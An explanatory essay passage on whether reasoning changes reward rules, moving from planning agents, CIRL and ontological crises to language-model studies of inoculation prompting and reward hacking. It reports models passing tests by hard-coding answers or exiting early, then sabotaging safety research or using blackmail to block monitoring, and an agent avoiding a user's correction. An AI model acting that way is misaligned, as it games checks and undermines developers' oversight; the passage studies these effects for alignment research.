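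Both sides can be right about different agents. The planner in the grid uses its reward rule whenever it compares moves, so it does aim at reward. Turner's argument better fits policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies after rewards arrive. The agent needn't use the rule when it acts, and once training has finished, the rule may not be part of the program. It then makes little sense to ask whether such an agent can change its reward rule by reasoning, though it might still change its aim that way.

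Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers agents that plan and keep learning from rewards, as he thinks people do. In his account, the reward function is a thing in the world, while an agent's desires attach to concepts in its learned model of the world. A simple updating process continually adjusts these desires to match the rewards. If the agent values an event at 10 and the event brings a reward of −5, the process might lower the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Byrnes compares this process to a little demon that edits desires without understanding them.

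This lets deliberation indirectly affect what a person learns to want, without changing the reward rule or the updating process. When a reward arrives, she may come to value her friends' company or the wine more, depending on which she is thinking about.

Byrnes argues that merely learning a fact doesn't create a desire. For example, a child who knows that eating sweets brings reward may learn years later that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. On this account, she won't automatically start wanting those signals, because her idea of sweets already predicts the reward, as the tone does in a blocking experiment.

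Byrnes also thinks that human reward signals depend partly on thoughts, though his model of the brain is not an established finding. In this model, when someone considers eating a salty cracker, one part of her brain predicts that the plan will supply salt. If she is short of salt, her brainstem, which has direct information about her body, then rewards the thought. If she remembered that the crackers were unsalted, the reward should disappear, even though the rule that makes salt rewarding would not have changed.

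### Inferring an unknown reward

A designer can build an agent that is unsure what its reward rule is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a human's reward function determines the rewards of both the human and a robot. The robot doesn't know this function at first and has to learn it from their interaction.

Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to value only red coins or only blue ones, at 1 each. A trip that brings back 10 coins of a single colour then has an expected value of 5, whether they are red or blue. The robot sees her walk past a red coin and pick up a blue one. It expects this with probability 0.8 if she values blue and 0.2 if she values red, so its probability that she values blue rises to 0.8. Ten blue coins now have an expected value of 8, and ten red ones 2. The robot now prefers the trip for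 blue coins through inference alone, without having received any coins.

If the robot then learns that someone had glued the red coin to the floor, what it saw is no longer evidence about her tastes, and both trips are worth 5 again. So the change behaves like a change of belief in a withdrawal test. The same rule, the human's, determines the robot's reward throughout. De Font-Reaulx cites this model as related to his own view that reward signals are evidence. The robot's designers can say what makes its estimates correct, which is harder to do for a person's estimates of basic value.

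The designer also has to specify how the robot infers rewards from human behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent never observes the true rewards, so it can't learn from its data how the human's behaviour relates to them. If the designer assumes that people always take what they like best, a robot that watches a dieter walk past the bakery every day will grow more confident that the dieter dislikes doughnuts. More reasoning from the same assumption won't correct the mistake.

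A more sophisticated assumption is that the human acts partly to teach the robot. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game, in which the human does this and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

Uncertainty also changes how an agent responds to correction. In the grid with the faulty rule, an agent that trusts the user goes to her as soon as possible, because what she tells it will help it pursue the right objective. The realistic agent avoids her because she would replace its objective. Building an agent whose rule simply changes as it learns wouldn't have the same effect, because according to the 2016 paper, a realistic agent of that sort would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent can thus welcome new conclusions about what is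 valuable if it treats them as information about a standard it already has, but resist them if it treats them as replacing that standard.

### When the model of the world changes

An agent can apply a rule about red coins only if its model of the world includes coins. As it learns more, it may replace that model with one that doesn't include the things its rule mentions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to use its old rule to judge which states are good.

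De Blanc proposes keeping the old rule U and constructing a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)). Much like the description φ(o) in the earlier formula, this map puts an outcome into terms that an existing rule can score.

He tests the idea on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A program searches for maps from each model to the other that make their predictions match as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one. The new second location maps to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle one to the old second or third with a probability of about a half each. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value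 of 1, and every other location is worth 0.

A different goal gives a less obvious result. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old third location, the new fourth location would now be worth 1 and the new middle about 0.5. The value for the middle comes from the old rule and a judgement about which old and new locations correspond, since nobody specified one for a five-part corridor.

That judgement makes the crisis more than ordinary reframing. The woman in the bakery can call a doughnut a lump of fat and later call it a treat again. An agent in a crisis has given up its old description because it was inaccurate, and the old rule doesn't determine what the new rule should be. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and his search found several locally best solutions. Two maps might predict equally well and still give different values.

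People face such crises too, as de Blanc notes. A conservationist might spend her life trying to save a rare warbler, then learn from geneticists that it is really two species when she has money to save only one. Her old aim gave full value to the warbler's survival and none to its extinction, so it doesn't settle whether saving one of the two counts as success, failure or something in between. She will have to think about it.

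If nothing in her earlier desires settled the matter, she has decided by reasoning what will count as success. She has extended her rule to a case it didn't cover. This goes further than finding a new means to an old end, though it doesn't overturn the rule. Someone who believes in fixed reward rules could say that she must have had a more general concern, perhaps for the variety of living things, that already settled the matter. She may have, but there is no reason to assume that everyone does.

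An agent can avoid crises of this kind if its rule refers only to its own sensory inputs, which a new theory of the world doesn't alter. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory for artificial agents because designers care about changes in the world, and sensory inputs are only a proxy for those. In people, some rewards may depend only on sensory signals, while others depend on concepts. Learning chemistry needn't change the reward from a sweet taste if the brain computes that reward from signals on the tongue. But a concern for a species, a nation or God depends on concepts that learning can split or eliminate, so deliberation can affect it more.

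### How far people resemble these agents

Comparing people with these agents assumes that a person has something like a program's reward rule. Butlin examines this assumption in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* because some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value, and studying human reward functions might be one way to find out. He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. His list of rewards resembles the nativist one but adds some social contact. It leaves out ice cream, books and particular friendships because people have to learn to value them.

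On this definition, nothing a person acquires by thinking could belong to her reward function. It suits Butlin's purpose, but it can't help settle whether thinking changes what rewards her.

Butlin doubts that people have a single reward function, even in the innate sense. People learn values through several systems, and each might have its own function. Or, if Juechems and Summerfield are right that value comes from goals, reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human valuation and there may be no such function at all. Butlin also raises a point close to the paradox of reward, that an organism has to infer how rewarding something is. If so, inference already helps produce rewards in humans, which it doesn't do in the grid.

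The argument for keeping one's current reward rule is weaker for a creature with several rules. Suppose one system in a smoker rewards nicotine and another rewards being able to run with his children. A drug would abolish the reward from nicotine. Taking it has a value of −8 under the first system's rule and +6 under the second's. He has no single current rule to decide by, so his choice may depend on which system has more influence when he plans. If the second does, he will take the drug and destroy one of his own reward rules, whereas a realistic agent with only the nicotine rule would refuse it.

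Unlike the agents, people also can't adopt a reward rule by selecting it, and they may not know what their current rule is. Balleine and Dickinson's sick rats kept working for sucrose that would have disgusted them, and a person might likewise protect a taste she has already lost. Human reward rules may still be flexible, and Ainslie (2024) maintains that the human reward process is more plastic than researchers generally recognise.

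The point that carries over best is that anyone considering a change in what she values has to judge the change by some standard, and different standards give different answers. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He seems to judge the first change as a hedonistic agent would, by the enjoyment he would have afterward, and he judges the second as a realistic agent would, by what he loves now. An argument that strawberry would please him just as much might therefore persuade him to acquire the taste, but a promise that he wouldn't miss his children gives him no reason to stop loving them.

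## Framing and reward in language models

Unlike a child, a language model can be copied, so a researcher can train two copies on the same problems with the same rewards and change only a sentence that describes the task. If the copies then behave differently, and the difference recurs when the researcher repeats the training, the description caused it.

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Its weights, which are billions of stored numbers, determine what is likely. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt x, a grader gives each answer y a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights θ. Leaving out some refinements, the adjustment is

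θ ← θ + αA∇log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y after x, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. α is the step size. A is the answer's reward minus the average reward of all the answers to that prompt. If one answer in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, A is 0.75 for the successful answer, which becomes more probable, and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four earn 1, A is 0 for every answer and the weights don't change.

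Reasoning within a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, θ. What the model writes joins the prompt and affects what it writes next, but a new conversation starts from the same weights without that text.

A program that checks answers by running tests gives an answer the same reward however the prompt describes the task. But the model's policy π(y | x) depends on the prompt x, so the description can still change what the model learns from the reward.

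### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025 two teams described inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. This amounts to setting A to 1 for every answer. Without a special prompt, the model learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training question, the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

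Tan and colleagues suggest that the request leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose the model can answer only in Spanish or English, and chooses Spanish with probability p. Each Spanish example then pushes it towards Spanish by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the request raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the push becomes about a tenth as strong.

One of their experiments supports this explanation. They first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They later trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using "You are Bob" in this training reduced the model's tendency to answer in Spanish about as much as explicitly requesting Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, for unclear reasons.

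The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. The models still learned the narrow habit but were much less likely to misbehave on other subjects. Training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also produced some misalignment, and the method reduced that too.

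Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model only on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs than it did after training without the request. With two of the four requests, it did better than before this training. They found similar benefits when the training data contained flattery, hostile Reddit replies or a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

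According to a participant in the online discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, the original theory was that a model that cheats on request is still learning to follow instructions. If so, training the model to answer honestly after the same request should teach it to disobey. But Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they did this, although one model became worse at following instructions. The participant, who had worked on the project, no longer believed the theory.

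Small changes in wording can make the method fail. One flattery prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and much of the benefit disappeared when Wichers and colleagues replaced "behave" with "respond". Preliminary results suggested that longer training weakened the effect in two settings, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* adds that models trained this way rarely correct a user's false claim, even if they stop flattering the user.

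### The same reward under another description

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how framing affects reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their models learned to reward hack, meaning that they got the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The models then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

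Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by hard-coding the expected answers. Models trained to hack under an ordinary prompt became broadly misaligned. Models trained to hack under a prompt that presented hacking as aligned behaviour scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

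Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the same description in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when someone argued against it, and rated its own hacks more favourably. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs trained on the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five others. None of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five gives a larger difference, so p is 1/126, or about 0.008.

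The documents had already made the model somewhat more misaligned before it learned to hack, mainly in a test where it could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour instead of breaking it. In a further experiment, documents linked hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a trait the original model didn't associate with hacking. This time the model learned the trait along with hacking.

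So a sentence in the prompt had an effect that thousands of documents did not, even though the documents changed the model's stated views. This is possibly because the sentence was in the prompt at every weight update. In Byrnes's account of human learning, too, what a person comes to want depends on what she is thinking about when she gets the reward. But Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked.

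Not every attempt to reproduce the Anthropic result has succeeded. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models, which learned to hack consistently but became misaligned only sometimes. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation. A reader commenting on the Golechha post pointed out that a prompt asking the model to hack had produced the highest average misalignment. Someone replied, agreeing that low rates and wide error bars made this hard to interpret. Because the models showed little misalignment, the experiment can't show much about whether inoculation prevents it.

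Azarbal and colleagues propose recontextualization, a method that uses one prompt when the model writes an answer and a different one when developers update the weights. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developers then train it on those answers as if it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour, which teaches it to behave well even when it has permission not to.

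| Procedure | Prompt when the model writes the answer | Prompt when the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation during reinforcement learning | Permits hacking | Permits hacking |
| Inoculation added afterwards | Neutral | Permits hacking |
| Recontextualization | Discourages hacking | Permits hacking |

The match between the two prompts seems to matter. When MacDiarmid's team instead added the permission afterwards, by rewriting the prompts of existing answers and fine-tuning on them, it didn't prevent misalignment. The effect can also run in the opposite direction. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Azarbal's team in which removing explanatory context from the training data increased reward hacking.

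In the experiments with rewards, the description changed which habits the reward strengthened. It did not change the reward rule, because the same tests set the reward under every description. If Turner is right about what reward does, the trained model may not contain such a rule.

### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

If inoculation only ties a behaviour to the training prompt, the behaviour should return when the prompt is used again. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 harmless examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The models said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90.

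The researchers trained other copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these copies rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, even in the unusual format, but did so almost every time with it.

The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also revived the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. Rozin's participants were similarly reluctant to drink from a bottle that truthfully said its contents were *not* sodium cyanide. In both cases, the negation had less effect than the words it was supposed to cancel. But when the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

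*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marked the unsafe training material. In one test, the model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and prompts that negated the original one often had an effect too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to revive a behaviour if it puts the model into an internal state close to the one it was in during training, and that this predicts revival better than similar wording does. These findings are correlations from two behaviours in one family of models.

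Part of the benefit may not depend on what the inoculation prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, could also keep habits from appearing later, because the model had learned to show them only after the prompt. An inoculation prompt could suppress wanted habits in the same way. Rewording it thousands of times often restored the wanted habit, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too.

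The meaning of an inoculation prompt still affects how well it works. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and that relevant prompts protected better than placebos. Some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to misbehave on cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the cue by mixing in good examples under neutral, unrelated or negated prompts.

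The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When they later restored the prompt, about 22 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and about 12 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, which may be one reason inoculation worked well at Anthropic. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much misalignment would appear if the prompt were restored after that kind of training.

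The usual test of removing the framing reveals less here, because the framing helps keep a bad habit from spreading and that benefit appears after the framing is removed. Restoring the framing is more informative, and shows that models can learn different things yet behave alike under an ordinary prompt.

### Rewards that a grader works out

Some rewards depend on reasoning. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model compares answers against written principles, and its judgements train a second model that supplies the reward. Developers can also have a model grade each answer directly against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

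Suppose a rubric for advice about a painkiller gives 6 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 1 for plain language. The grader finds no warning and is about to award 7 points. Then it rereads the answer, finds the warning halfway through a long sentence, and awards 10. If it then found that the warning was about a different medicine, the score would go back to 7.

The grader's deliberation therefore sets the reward in a way that it couldn't when a program ran the tests. But it applies the reward rule without changing it, because for the model in training, the rule is the whole procedure that turns answers into points, including the grader's weights and instructions. While these stay fixed, the grader's reasoning is part of calculating R.

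A rubric that asks for "fair" advice leaves more to reasoning. The grader may have to decide whether it is fair to recommend a cheaper drug with worse side effects, and its instructions may not settle this. Like de Blanc's agent with its five-part corridor, it has to extend a rule to a case that the rule's writers didn't foresee. The developers still decide whether to accept the result. Golechha and colleagues, for example, revised the graders in their misalignment tests after the graders had counted gibberish and misread questions as misaligned. The same answer could then get a different score because people had changed the instructions.

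Changing the grader's weights can also change the rule. The model that Jose and Stastny trained rated its own reward hacks more favourably after training on the invented documents. Their tests set the reward, so these ratings did not affect it. If the model had been its own grader, the same hacks could have earned more under the same rubric. But training would have caused that change, whereas a grader that only reasoned its way to approving one hack would grade the next answer with its old weights.

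Developers can also keep a model's deliberation away from the grader. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. MacDiarmid's team, too, removed the reasoning before grading. The model then can't earn points by putting a persuasive justification in its reasoning, but one in its answer could still sway the grader. The reasoning also affects learning indirectly, because if it leads to a good answer, training makes both more likely.

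### Reflection and the next conversation

A model can also change its stated values when someone asks it to reflect. For example, a user might ask whether loyalty to a friend matters more than honesty, and the model might choose loyalty. After listing what the friend's other acquaintances would lose by being deceived, it might choose honesty. If the user then asks again in a new conversation, the model is as likely to choose loyalty as it was at first, because its weights have not changed.

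The change therefore disappears when the reflection is removed, but this follows from how the system works and doesn't need an experiment to show it. Some products save notes from one conversation and add them to the next. A note such as "honesty comes first" could preserve the new answer, and deleting the note would remove it. In the terms used for people, the note changes φ or g.

A model's stated values can persist after reflection and still poorly predict what it will learn. Jose and Stastny's document-trained model continued to approve of reward hacking more than the original model did, even when they asked it to criticise its own views and drew it into debates about them. The later training produced more misalignment, although those conversations would have led someone to expect hacking to do little further harm. OpenAI's *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* also trained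 models on documents before reinforcement learning. According to Jose and Stastny, the improvements in alignment often disappeared in more realistic tests or after the later training.

Reasoning can have a lasting effect if developers train on it. In another version of the trivia experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false answers from a different model. With the inoculation prompt restored, 18.4 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned. When the model that wrote the false answers had reasoned first, the figure was 6.3 per cent if the reasoning was removed from the training data and 3.1 per cent if it was included. In its reasoning, that model typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which made the lie look innocent.

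DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote no reasoning during the final test, so the effect persisted without the text that produced it. But the model had learned from another model's reasoning, and most of the improvement occurred even without that reasoning. This is evidence that explanations can shape what a model learns in training, but it doesn't show that a model acquired new values by reflecting.

A closer experiment would have a model reflect on a conflict between two values and then train it on its own reflections. A second copy would train on equally long reflections about an unrelated subject, and a third would train only on the conclusions of the first copy's reflections. The researchers would ask all three about new conflicts, without reminding them of the reflections in the prompt. They would then train the first copy on a convincing refutation of its main argument. If its choices returned to what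 they were before it trained on the reflections, they had depended on the argument. If they didn't, the choices might have become independent of the argument, or the refutation might have changed only what the model said about it, as the documents about hacking seem to have done.

Even a lasting change in such a model wouldn't show that honesty had become rewarding to it, because the reward came from a grader outside the model and stopped when training did. An ordinary conversation leaves no trace in the model because developers choose to keep the weights fixed while it is in use. We can't infer much about people from this, since their brains keep learning as they think. Benoit's participants, for example, came to like places more after a few minutes of imagining their friends there.

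The experiments with rewards suggest testing whether the description of a rewarded act changes what people learn from the reward. Researchers could pay two groups for the same bluffs in a card game, telling one that bluffing is part of the game and the other that it breaks the rules but nobody checks. If the second group later cheated more on an unrelated task, the researchers would need a third group, given the second group's instructions but no money for bluffing, to find out whether the payments had contributed.
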